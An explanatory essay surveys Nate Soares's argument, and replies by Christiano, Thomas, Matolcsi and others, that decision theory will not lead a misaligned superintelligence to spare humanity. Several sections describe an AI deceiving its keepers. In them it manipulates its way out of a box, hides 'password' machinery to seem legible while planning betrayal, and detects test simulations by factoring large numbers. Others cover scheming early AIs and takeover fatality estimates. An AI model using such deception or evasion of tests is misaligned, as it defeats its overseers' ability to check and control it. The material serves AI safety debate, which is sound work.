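# Nate Soares's argument that decision theory will not make a misaligned AI spare humanity

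## What is the hope that Soares rejects, and what is the core of the objection?

In October 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an online essay titled "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things". Rob Bensinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky helped edit it, and Yudkowsky wrote a few of its paragraphs. A misaligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people and lacks the goals its makers intended to give it. Soares expects such an AI to take everything within reach for its own purposes and to kill everyone in doing so. He argues against the hope, held by some people who take that danger seriously, that decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, would give the AI a reason to spare humanity.

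The standard example is the paperclipper, a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips stand for whatever worthless thing a botched training process might leave an AI wanting. Soares cites a tweet by Will Eden, who suggested that a paperclipper might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds, and says he often hears the idea. The argument is roughly that humans create the AI, which is a large favour from its point of view. On some theories of rational choice, clever agents do well by returning favours even when nobody can force them to, so a superintelligence might return this one.

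David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces older, related ideas to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 to SL4, an online forum. Nelson imagined a rogue AI, released by accident in 2040, that wants only to finish a long calculation and will turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. People in 2007 could publicly promise that, if humanity ends up with a friendly AI instead, they will have it build a copy of the rogue, feed the copy the same observations, and watch what it does. If the copy attacks humanity, they will switch it off, and if it spares humanity, they will let it finish its calculation. The real rogue, having read the promise, could not be sure it wasn't the copy. Nelson gave the scheme a low but non-zero chance of working. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the general idea "anthropic capture",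 in which an AI that suspects it is in a simulation tries to please whoever is running it.

Nelson's rogue needs no unusual theory of rationality, because if it may be the copy, sparing people may cause its reward in the ordinary way. The game-theoretic hope depends on something stranger, that an AI which knows it is in the real world and has already won would still give something up in return for having been released. A puzzle about boxes explains why anyone would believe that.

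### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the usual form of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has since left. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

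Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent weighs only what its act physically causes. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000. So a CDT agent takes both, the predictor expects this, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of rival theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The family includes functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, and updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but if both work, both will show 7336. The agent and the predictor's model of it are related in the same way. An FDT agent therefore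 expects to find the million after taking both boxes only if the predictor has made an error, so it takes one box and usually gets the million.

An FDT agent takes a correlation between its choice and an outcome into account only when something else acts on a prediction of what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and separately gives them cancer. Smokers in that world get cancer more often, but the lesion contains no model of anybody's choice, so an FDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes.

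The prediction needn't be good. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever way the agent chooses, and the agent values each dollar equally. Taking one box is then worth *p* × 1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. One box is better when

*p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which simplifies to *p* > 0.5005. This is the 50.05% threshold that Soares gives in the essay. Equivalently, choosing one box has to raise the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point, because the $1,000 forgone is a thousandth of the million at stake. So a very weak link between the choice and the prediction will do, provided that there is one.

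### Cooperation without friendliness

The same reasoning lets LDT agents cooperate where CDT agents cannot. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, so neither has a reputation to protect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent plays against her psychological twin, who is in a separate room. If both cooperate they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT twins both defect. An FDT agent cooperates because she recognizes that her twin is following the same reasoning and will make the same choice, so they will either get $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each.

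Cooperation doesn't require twins. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes a program, FairBot, that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of S, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves S, and both programs cooperate. The result comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others. Christiano later became a leading critic of Soares on the fate of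 humanity. FairBot also can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as the system proves only truths.

Soares's essay argues against an impression that such results can easily give, which is that sufficiently advanced agents are nice to one another, and perhaps to anyone who deals with them in good faith.

### Omicron and the cooperate-rock

Soares's first counterexample changes one detail of Newcomb's problem. An entity named Omicron decides to put $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, then tells an LDT agent that it may take either or both. The agent takes both. This astonishes a watching CDT agent, which had heard that LDT agents take one box. But LDT agents take one box when doing so goes with a fuller box, and Omicron filled this one without regard to what the agent would do.

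The second counterexample is a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever happens, so an LDT agent defects and collects the larger payoff. The rock's counterpart in formal work is CooperateBot, a program in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that cooperates with every opponent. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. FairBot is therefore a poor guide to the paperclipper, which has no rule of fairness to follow and would defect for the extra payoff.

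In the hope that Soares rejects, humans play the role of Newcomb's predictor. Releasing the AI corresponds to filling the box, and the AI's later generosity corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. Soares thinks humans are much more like Omicron, or the rock. They will release the AI because they misjudge it or because a competitor is close behind, and they would do so even if it planned to give them nothing. Rewarding them therefore gains the AI no paperclips, so it turns them into paperclips instead.

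The arithmetic of the boxes applies here too. Suppose an AI that would later hand over a share *f* of its winnings has a chance *a* of release, while one that would hand over nothing has a chance *b*. Handing over the share is the better policy only if (1 − *f*) × *a* is greater than *b*. If the share is half the universe, being willing to give it up must more than double the AI's chance of release. For a small share, a much smaller increase is enough, so the argument is strongest against large shares. If *a* and *b* are equal, though, no share is worth handing over, however small. Soares's case rests on the claim that the two are practically equal when humans face a mind they do not understand, which is a claim about people and machines that decision theory cannot establish.

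Soares adds the qualification that how an LDT agent treats a cooperate-rock depends on whom else it expects to meet. For example, 10% of players might be rocks, while the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the twins' payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everybody averages $1,000,000. An agent that cheats the rocks gets $1,001,000 from each rock and at most $1,000 from each other player, for an average of at most $101,000. The LDT agent therefore cooperates with the rock, entirely for its own profit.

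Those payoffs make sparing the rock look easy, since cheating it gains only $1,000. In Soares's bargain, cheating humanity gains half of what he calls the universe-shard, the part of the universe reachable from Earth before the cosmic horizon or advanced aliens set a limit. He also weights the other players by how many paperclips they could offer, since a paperclipper would care about nothing else. He guesses that too few of them would punish the betrayal of a rock to change the result. The qualification leaves open whether someone elsewhere might offer enough, which is a factual question about the rest of the cosmos.

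Not all of the essay's first readers gave up the hope. By 25 October, Noosphere89 (2022) had tried to revive it in *Logical Decision Theories*.

### Does the argument need functional decision theory?

FDT has been poorly received by academic philosophers. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz published the objections he had raised as a referee when Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper to a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. In one of his examples, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom attract blackmail. Schwarz calls this advice insane, given that the blackmail is already under way, though he grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His more technical complaint is that FDT requires an agent to suppose that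 a mathematical function has an output it does not have, and that Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for working out what would follow. Newcomb's problem also remains in dispute. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) presents a realistic version in which the poverty of CDT agents, if it counts against CDT, counts equally against FDT.

None of this saves the hope, because Soares's argument assumes only that the AI does whatever gets it the most of what it wants. If the philosophers who favour CDT are right, and the AI agrees with them, a paperclipper is even less likely to reward people for releasing it. By the time it can reward anyone, it has already been released, and nothing it does can cause that release.

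The theory is unfinished, which leaves a little room for the hope. Soares uses "LDT" for whatever the correct and complete theory turns out to be, and lists an account of logical counterfactuals among the missing pieces, which is close to Schwarz's complaint. One commenter on the essay suggested that how much logical correlation an agent sees between itself and others may be a free parameter, so one AI might see it only with near-perfect copies of itself while another sees it with anything that reasons remotely as it does. But the commenter expected no effect that humans could steer towards a good outcome. Another commenter placed some hope in a version of UDT that reasons from a point at which the agent does not yet know which agent it is, and so might have turned out to be human. Its proposer admitted that this could be crazy, and a paperclipper that already knows what it wants would need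 some reason, in terms of paperclips, to adopt that standpoint.

### Where the confusion came from

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, put part of the blame on Yudkowsky. Some fifteen years earlier, Dai had claimed in a note that being smart can be a handicap in certain games. Yudkowsky replied that smart players would know that others expected them to defect when nobody could see, and so would make cooperation the smart choice. In the comments on Soares's essay, Dai read this reply as implying that humans could coordinate with an LDT agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they did not wrongly expect it to defect. In the AI case, humans would cooperate by building an unaligned superintelligence, and it would cooperate by treating them well.

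Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever meant more than that such agents coordinate well with each other. He explained that the "dumb" players in the old discussion could not compute certain pseudorandom numbers but could otherwise simulate their opponents faithfully, and that he had not realised the discussion was about humans. Dai pointed out that his own note mentioned humans in its first paragraph, and that Yudkowsky had gone on to discuss the computation in Dai's head. Dai seems to be right about that, but the old comment he quotes also contains the condition Soares relies on. In that comment, Yudkowsky warned that a person who fails to compute correctly what the other agent will do will suffer for it, because their action then does not depend on the agent's.

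Another participant applied the condition to AI, arguing that an AI has a reason to treat humans well only if their choice to build it depended on whether it would. Dai objected that the prisoner's dilemma, as originally defined, does not let either player condition their choice on the other's, and that Yudkowsky introduced the idea of doing so by simulation or logical inference. Dai is right about the history, but without that idea the AI defects. Dai also argued that Yudkowsky had once been too optimistic about how well humans could predict such an AI. The other participant suspected that learning to predict it well enough could be harder than giving it the right goals.

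## Could humans bargain with the AI, test it in simulations or threaten it?

Humans might hope to stop being a cooperate-rock by locking the AI up and setting terms for its release. Soares examines this plan in a dialogue with an imaginary opponent who has a paperclipper locked in a box. The AI gets nothing while it stays there. If the opponent releases it on condition that it hands over half the universe, it gets the other half, so it seems better off agreeing.

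Soares's first reply, which he repeats throughout, is "It hacks through you like butter." A superintelligence that can communicate with its keepers can manipulate them into releasing it without giving anything in return. Even if it couldn't, the decision would belong to some bureaucracy that would release it because a competitor was close behind. And if the decision did belong to one person whom the AI couldn't manipulate, that person would still have to work out whether this AI would keep its side of the bargain.

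A keeper who only partly understands the AI might reason that it looks like the kind of agent that honours bargains. If the keeper sees a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe, humanity's expected share is a quarter, which is better than the next laboratory's AI is likely to offer. Soares thinks this reasoning is fatal, because the keeper would also release the many AIs that look the same but intend to give nothing. Long after its release, the AI can work out that the keeper was guessing and would have released it even if it had planned to cheat, so it keeps everything.

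Suppose one misaligned AI, a sharer, would hand over half the universe, and an otherwise identical AI, a traitor, would keep everything. Sharing is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the AI's chance of release, and a keeper who guesses releases both kinds equally often. A keeper who judges both kinds correctly with probability *q* releases a sharer with probability *q* and a traitor with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* has to exceed two-thirds. That is demanding because the two AIs differ only in what they will do after they have won. Soares grants that people would probably approve aligned AIs more often than misaligned ones, but they could do so and still be unable to tell these two misaligned AIs apart.

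### Passwords and rival bidders

An AI that would keep its side of a bargain has a strong incentive to make its mind legible to the humans holding it. Soares argues that it has an even stronger incentive to seem legible while planning to cheat, since cheating successfully would get it twice as many paperclips as keeping the bargain.

He illustrates this with a password. The paperclipper adds machinery to a part of its mind that humans cannot read. The keeper understands most of the mind, sees that it looks cooperative, and releases the AI. An alien superintelligence later inspects the same mind and sees that it cooperates only with those who understand it well enough to know its password, "potato". The alien says "potato" and gets cooperation, while the humans get nothing. So the AI can cheat its makers and still be able to trade with more capable strangers.

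The trick's extra machinery may scare off aliens who can't quite follow it. Soares doesn't know where the balance lies, but he doubts that all the aliens together would offer half a universe-shard's worth of goods. Drake Thomas, who has worked as an independent alignment researcher and at the AI company Anthropic, questions this in a comment on the essay. He suggests that aliens might have far more than that to offer an AI whose goals leave plenty of room for mutual gain.

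Thomas also works out how a rival team's AI can underbid the humans, a problem that Soares only mentions. Suppose AI *A*, which wants paperclips, is in the box, and the next team will carelessly release AI *B*, which wants staples. The keeper demands half the universe for humanity. *A* can make a better bargain with *B* without communicating, by predicting what *B* would agree to. *A* refuses the keeper's terms and stays in the box, and *B*, once released, makes three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. *A* gets three-quarters instead of half, *B* gets a quarter instead of nothing, and humanity gets nothing.

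But *B* arrives later and can reach slightly less of the universe. If the delay puts a fraction *d* of what *A* could have reached beyond *B*'s reach, *B* can outbid the keeper only when the keeper asks for more than *d*. For a delay of six months and a sphere ten billion light-years in radius, ignoring the expansion of space, *d* is about 3 × 0.5 / 10¹⁰, or one or two parts in ten billion. Thomas guesses that the keeper could still hold out for "a solid galaxy or ten", which would be plenty for the people now alive but far less than half.

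### Does the keeper need a bargain at all?

Even an honest AI needs to know what it has promised. Soares imagines an AI's keeper who wants half the universe turned into diamonds and explains that a diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI replies that this leaves a lot open and that it doesn't think in anything like English. "The good" is much harder to define than diamonds. The keeper must also check that the AI's commitment contains exactly the right concept and that no hidden part of the AI's mind will later overwrite the commitment. Soares equates getting the concept right with outer alignment, the problem of specifying the goal an AI should have.

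Soares concludes that humans who can do all this don't need a logical bargain. They could build a superintelligence with whatever goals it happens to have and keep it suspended on disk unless it writes the code for a second AI. The humans must be able to verify that this second AI would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. If the first AI refuses, they can store it and try another.

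This identifies the right difficulty but slightly overstates it. As a commenter pointed out, checking a design may be easier than producing one. Soares's own scheme relies on that, since the captive AI writes the code and the humans only check it. The scheme is also still a bargain, one that gives the AI a 0.1% share. Thomas doubts that AIs would settle for so little. Suppose the humans offer each AI one star and move on to the next if it refuses. An AI with a chance *p* of being the one they build can expect *p* stars if every AI accepts. If all the possible AIs hold out for half the universe and divide it in proportion to their chances, each can expect *p* times half a universe. AIs that can predict one another would therefore hold out, and humans with a competitor close behind could not wait forever.

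Thomas also denies that specifying what the AI must deliver is a separate obstacle. Because the AI wants to get out, the keeper can tell it to work out what humans would want, put that in precise terms and teach them enough to check the result, and can keep it in the box if it objects that this is too difficult. Thomas sees nothing else preventing small bargains if the keeper is unhackable and can fully understand a mind that tries to be legible, but describes the obstacles to getting such a keeper as massive. The comment shortens Soares's list of obstacles but doesn't make a bargain much more achievable, because an ordinary keeper would have to rely on a contract drafted by the AI, which has the most to gain from a bad one.

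### Deals with weaker AIs

Other researchers have considered making deals with AIs that can't yet overpower everyone. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines a laboratory in March 2028 whose AI has automated software engineering. The safety team can't tell whether the AI is scheming, that is, hiding its own aims while appearing to share its makers'. A deal with such an AI might help prevent a takeover by a more dangerous successor. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the AI could have a reason to accept because it might be able to attempt a takeover but not be sure of success.

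*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* separates goods that humans can check on delivery from promises that they can check only later. For example, an AI could reveal where it had sabotaged safety research, and people could check whether it was telling the truth. Soares's keeper needs a promise about the distant future, so his objection doesn't apply to trades for goods that can be checked on delivery.

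The AI, in turn, can't tell whether a human offer is genuine. Developers can train it on invented documents or tamper with what it reads, and today's AIs have no secure source of information. The taxonomy tentatively recommends halting some research on implanting false beliefs in AIs, so that future AIs would have reason to trust human offers.

### Simulations run by present-day humans

Testing the AI in simulations works only if humans can fool it. Soares's opponent proposes training the young paperclipper in increasingly complex games, so that it is never sure whether it has reached the real world and keeps trying to please whoever may be running the game.

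Soares expects the AI to know whether it is in the real world or a simulation. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation people can run inside it. It is also the first setting where the AI finds a convincing account of its own origin, and where the computers it runs on are part of the world it observes. A simulation would also have to reproduce the effects of superhuman actions correctly. If the AI makes brilliant trades on the world's stock markets, for example, prices will depend on how a great many people react, which would be very hard to fake without simulating their brains.

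The AI can also test whether it is in a simulation by using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Thomas imagines it building a planet-sized computer to factor a 4,096-bit number of the kind used in cryptography. The AI could check the answer almost instantly by multiplying the factors, so the simulation would have to actually factor the number to avoid detection. A convincing simulator therefore needs more computing power than the AI appears to have. Thomas adds that people who could simulate realistic humans would do better to have them spend thousands of simulated years on alignment research. Another commenter replied that the simulated humans might build an unfriendly superintelligence too.

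Only an AI that has already built an enormous computer, presumably after taking over, could run the factoring test. An AI that had to decide earlier would have less evidence about whether it was in a simulation. Even so, present-day humans would have to fake an entire economy to fool it, and Matolcsi concedes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that they could not. His proposal relies instead on simulations run by a far more advanced civilisation.

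### Paying the AI out of its own gift

Soares's opponent then proposes running the simulations later. Humans would use some of their half of the universe-shard to run many copies of the paperclipper, which would face the same decision and receive a reward if they were generous. An AI that can't tell whether it is the original or a copy should then be generous too.

Suppose the reward is 1% of the universe-shard. If the AI betrays humanity, nobody will have the resources to run the copies, so it must be the original, and the whole universe-shard becomes paperclips, for a score of 1. If it gives humanity half the universe-shard, it is probably a copy, but the paperclips come only from the half the original keeps and the 0.01 reward, for a score of 0.51. Betrayal scores higher, so the AI betrays humanity.

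Running more copies doesn't help. It makes an AI that gives humans a share more likely to be a copy, but it adds no paperclips. If the AI gives up a share *g* and gets back *w*, it ends up with 1 − *g* + *w*, and *w* can't exceed *g* because the humans have nothing else to give. At best the AI breaks even, and only if the humans give everything back. Matolcsi accepts this too, and would take the reward from worlds in which humans succeed in aligning their AI.

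### Threats

The calculation changes if the AI cares only about its own sensory rewards and not about how many paperclips exist. Soares thinks that giving it such a goal would be a feat of alignment, but he considers the case anyway. In his scenario, people in the few worlds where humanity survives run a vast number of copies of the AI and give zero reward to every copy that betrays them. Nearly every instance that has to choose whether to spare humanity is then a copy, so sparing humanity seems to earn more reward.

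This is a threat in the technical sense, a commitment to harm another agent to change its behavior, even though carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Soares holds that LDT agents do not give in to threats, because an agent that gives in attracts more of them. For the threat to have any force, the humans would need to understand the AI well enough to tell that it will refuse, and then punish it anyway, knowing that this achieves nothing. Soares says that if they make the threat only because it might work, they have already lost.

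Humans might be stubborn or confused enough to punish the AI for refusing their demands, even if the threat could not change its behavior. Soares first replies that the punishment would then not really depend on whether the AI gives in. That is hard to accept, because people who punish only the AIs that refuse do make the outcome depend on refusal, whatever their reasons. His better reply is that giving in to stubborn humans would encourage others the AI might meet to threaten it too. An alien, for example, would have a reason to remove its own capacity to back down and hide the evidence, so that it seemed to have been stubborn all along.

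Whether the AI does better by refusing to give in to threats depends on which agents might threaten it. In a simple model, which is not Soares's own, *n* stubborn agents threaten the AI whatever its policy, and *m* opportunists threaten it only if its policy is to give in. The AI loses *c* each time it gives in and *h* each time it refuses. It loses (*n* + *m*)*c* in total if it always gives in and *nh* if it always refuses, so refusing is better when *m*/*n* > *h*/*c* − 1. If the punishment is ten times as bad as the demand, refusing is better only when there are more than nine opportunists for every stubborn agent. Soares expects the opportunists to predominate, but he calls this a "pretty-strong guess".

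It is also unclear what counts as a threat. One commenter on Soares's essay noted that the AI is implicitly threatening humanity too. Harm also has to be measured from some baseline. In Nelson's scheme, people switch off any copy that attacks them, but they never had to run the copy at all, so perhaps they are only withdrawing a favour. Matolcsi insists on offers instead of threats, and suggests that even an uncooperative copy could go on living on a server. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* still warned that fooling young superintelligences would probably bring retaliation from adult ones.

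In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni gives more general reasons to doubt that capable agents will always avoid conflict. A fight leaves both sides worse off than some possible settlement, but each must choose before it knows what the other will do. Suppose an agent gains 1 if the other side yields to its demand and loses 0.1 if they fight. The demand is worth making whenever the chance that the other side yields is above one in eleven. An agent that minds the damage less, or is more confident that the other will yield, has less reason to hold back.

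LDT doesn't remove the problem. Two agents may both want to avoid a fight but disagree about which settlement to accept. Each has a reason to commit before learning what the other has done, since an agent that waits is easier to exploit. Even if both regard LDT as the ideal, they may model the situation differently, so neither can assume that the other will be as moderate as it is. DiGiovanni also sees no clear selection pressure toward LDT agents, because a CDT agent can commit to a useful policy whenever others will see the commitment and respond to it.

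DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. An AI that differed in these ways from the agents Soares describes might give in to a human threat. It might also make its own threats, and it would be far more able than humans to carry them out.

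## Would sparing humanity be cheap enough for the AI to do it anyway?

Most of Soares's essay concerns half the universe-shard, but near the end his imagined opponent asks for only a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. Promising that share is worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of release by even one part in 10²⁴. To refuse, the AI would have to be extraordinarily sure that the humans' decision did not depend on its plans. The opponent doubts that any mind could be that sure, but Soares thinks a superintelligence could.

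Soares puts the evidence required at "75ish" independent coin tosses. The figure is nearer 80, since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. With a star at stake, the AI could use a star's worth of resources to study how humans think, and it could scan their brains. Soares grants that a person might have more than a 10⁻²⁴ chance of reading the AI's intentions correctly. But a correct reading would leave evidence. If the AI can see that its keepers never noticed the hidden password, for example, it can be very confident that they were guessing.

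This addresses the AI's doubts about its keepers but not doubts about its own reasoning. An AI that thought there was a one-in-a-trillion chance it had the wrong decision theory would be a trillion times less certain than the calculation requires. But such doubts would help humanity only if they favoured sparing people over everything else a mistaken AI might have reason to do.

Soares concedes that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. An AI whose goals need only limited resources might lose little by giving up its last star. He still guesses that humanity would get nothing, but he acknowledges that his numbers may be wrong and that the AI might give people "a few kilograms of computronium", matter arranged for computing, on which they could live as software.

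### What would the AI gain by killing everyone?

Christiano posted his main reply about cost under a later piece by Soares, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), rather than under the 2022 essay. The later piece considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and Soares gives several reasons why it would kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy to start its first projects sooner. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell that captures all the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, so killing them would be easier than guarding against a rival.

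Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Sparing them would mainly slow the AI's industrialisation, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable. He thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. By comparison, he considers the energy in the biosphere negligible, along with the danger humans would pose to a very powerful AI. Even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion.

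If sparing humanity takes such a small share of the AI's resources, a very faint preference can be enough to make the AI do it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. Weak decision-theoretic reasons might also be enough, because humans would gladly trade away more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology on which an AI would almost certainly not care at all about the civilisation that created it.

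Christiano nevertheless expects a takeover to be terrible, with about a 50% chance of billions of deaths. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between AIs. Moving a few days faster gains the AIs as a group almost nothing, but it can win one of them a much larger share, so each may sacrifice people to get ahead. A weaker AI might kill a great many people during the takeover because it had no safer way to win. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a data centre or disliking people. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI killing people out of pure indifference.

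In his answer, Soares admitted that he hadn't thought much about the question. He expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for wars between AIs. He said he was not arguing with high confidence that humanity would get nothing, and he mentioned a spare asteroid and an alien zoo as possible futures. But he thought these mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe, which humanity could have filled with things worth having.

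### How much would a delay cost?

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one five-billionth of those an expanding civilisation could reach. A one-month delay would therefore lose the AI about one sixty-billionth of them, which is within Christiano's range.

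The AI could lose more by sparing humanity if expanding aliens took territory before it arrived. Matolcsi argues that the nearest such aliens must be at least a hundred million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have conquered the Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of its resources. If aliens at that distance surrounded the AI, the loss by volume would be about three times as large, but still tiny.

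Even so, a month's delay loses the AI more than ten trillion times as much as giving up the star system Soares's opponent asked for. The AI can therefore more easily refuse on the grounds that its keepers were guessing, because it needs only about 36 coin tosses' worth of confidence instead of 80. Christiano's case must then depend mainly on the AI having some other reason to spare people.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, argued in the comments on Matolcsi's proposal that the figures leave out the danger to the AI. Until the AI has secured its victory, another hostile AI could appear or an asteroid could strike during any year it holds back from turning the Earth into the best possible base. If a year's restraint added even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be a hundred times Matolcsi's upper figure.

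Matolcsi accepts that an AI still fighting for control might kill a great many people, but doesn't see why it would need to hunt down everyone in Argentina. He also expects a sensible AI to spend time making sure its successors share its goals before it sends them across the universe, and it could build its industry on Mars in the meantime. A long delay therefore seems unlikely to set the AI back much. This reasoning is much weaker for the first months, when killing people might help the AI win.

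### Would the AI care at all?

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that an AI that doesn't want to spare humanity won't do so just because it would lose little. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in a Dyson sphere to keep the Earth lit would give up that fraction of the sunlight it could collect. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he would hardly notice. People couldn't expect to buy the sunlight either, because the AI could probably use it to make more of what it values than they could.

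Yudkowsky meant this to refute only the claim that the size of the solar system makes people safe. It doesn't answer Christiano, who thinks the AI's concern for people is unlikely to be exactly zero. Soares addresses that possibility elsewhere. A footnote to his 2022 essay mentions the hope that training might make an AI compassionate. He thinks achieving this is about as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, and refers readers to his post "Niceness is unnatural" for his reasons. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he says nearly the same about making an AI care even a tiny bit in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals.

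Christiano challenged this in a comment on another of Soares's posts, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free". By kindness he means some concern for what weak creatures that actually exist want for themselves. Humans are the only example so far of a smart mind, and he thinks they devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. He would therefore find it surprising for anyone to be 90% sure that AIs will devote less than a trillionth. He argues that the messier a mind's preferences are, the more chances there are for a trillionth of them to be kind, and that training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose such a small trait. AIs also learn by imitating humans, and people expect them to behave kindly.

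Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of historical accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of living among allies. Christiano replies that if so many separate things can produce kindness, it is probably not a fluke. He finds more persuasive Yudkowsky's argument that evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter. If kindness were a handicap in that training, it might eventually disappear.

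Soares's main objection is that there are many ways to care about a weak creature's preferences, and most of them would not give people a future they would want. An AI might grant everyone's wishes and let them ruin themselves. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up. Soares suspects that even humans who met a young alien species would try to improve the aliens instead of giving them what they asked for. Christiano answers that ordinary people trying to help the aliens would notice if the aliens regarded the help as murder, and would try something else.

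The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but warp them, though he committed only to a chance of at least one in a thousand. Another participant feared that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, and that death might then be preferable. Christiano thinks AIs are much less likely than humans to develop spite, because they would gain little from it during training.

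Soares denies only that decision theory would give an AI a reason to spare humanity, so an AI that spared people because it cared about them would not contradict his essay. Christiano, as far as he can separate the two, puts more weight on the decision-theoretic reasons than on kindness.

### Is it misleading to say that everyone will die?

One participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* objected to how Soares and Yudkowsky talk to the public. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The participant argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will survive than about who controls distant galaxies. If Yudkowsky's claim is false, it frightens people into supporting a cause that he and Soares care about for a different reason. Similarly, the participant said, climate activists shouldn't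 claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill the whole human race.

Soares replied that every plausible future he could see for humanity involved something he would call death, such as the destruction of everyone's bodies, even if an AI or aliens later revived their minds. People who believe in an afterlife don't mention it when they warn their friends about lethal dangers. He agreed that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome unlikely. In the later exchange about kindness, Christiano partly persuaded him that failing to mention stored brains could mislead people, and Soares considered adding footnotes.

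This defence works better for stored brains than for living people. Christiano claims that an AI might well accept a short delay and leave people physically alive. Soares is confident that it would not, which is hard to reconcile with his admission that he had given the details little thought.

Matolcsi sharpened the charge in 2024, arguing that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children, but wouldn't commit a billionth of humanity's future resources to preventing it, should admit to caring mainly about the cosmos. Habryka answered that talk of billions of deaths understates the danger, because losing humanity's entire future is far worse. Christiano doesn't think the stronger claim is needed, since a 50% chance that AI kills everyone is practically as alarming as a 95% chance. One of his readers disagreed, worrying that people would imagine the other 50% as a small utopia.

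### How many people would a takeover kill?

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* originally put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and later lowered it to about 20%. Ryan Greenblatt gave more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* in September 2025. He expects a takeover to kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

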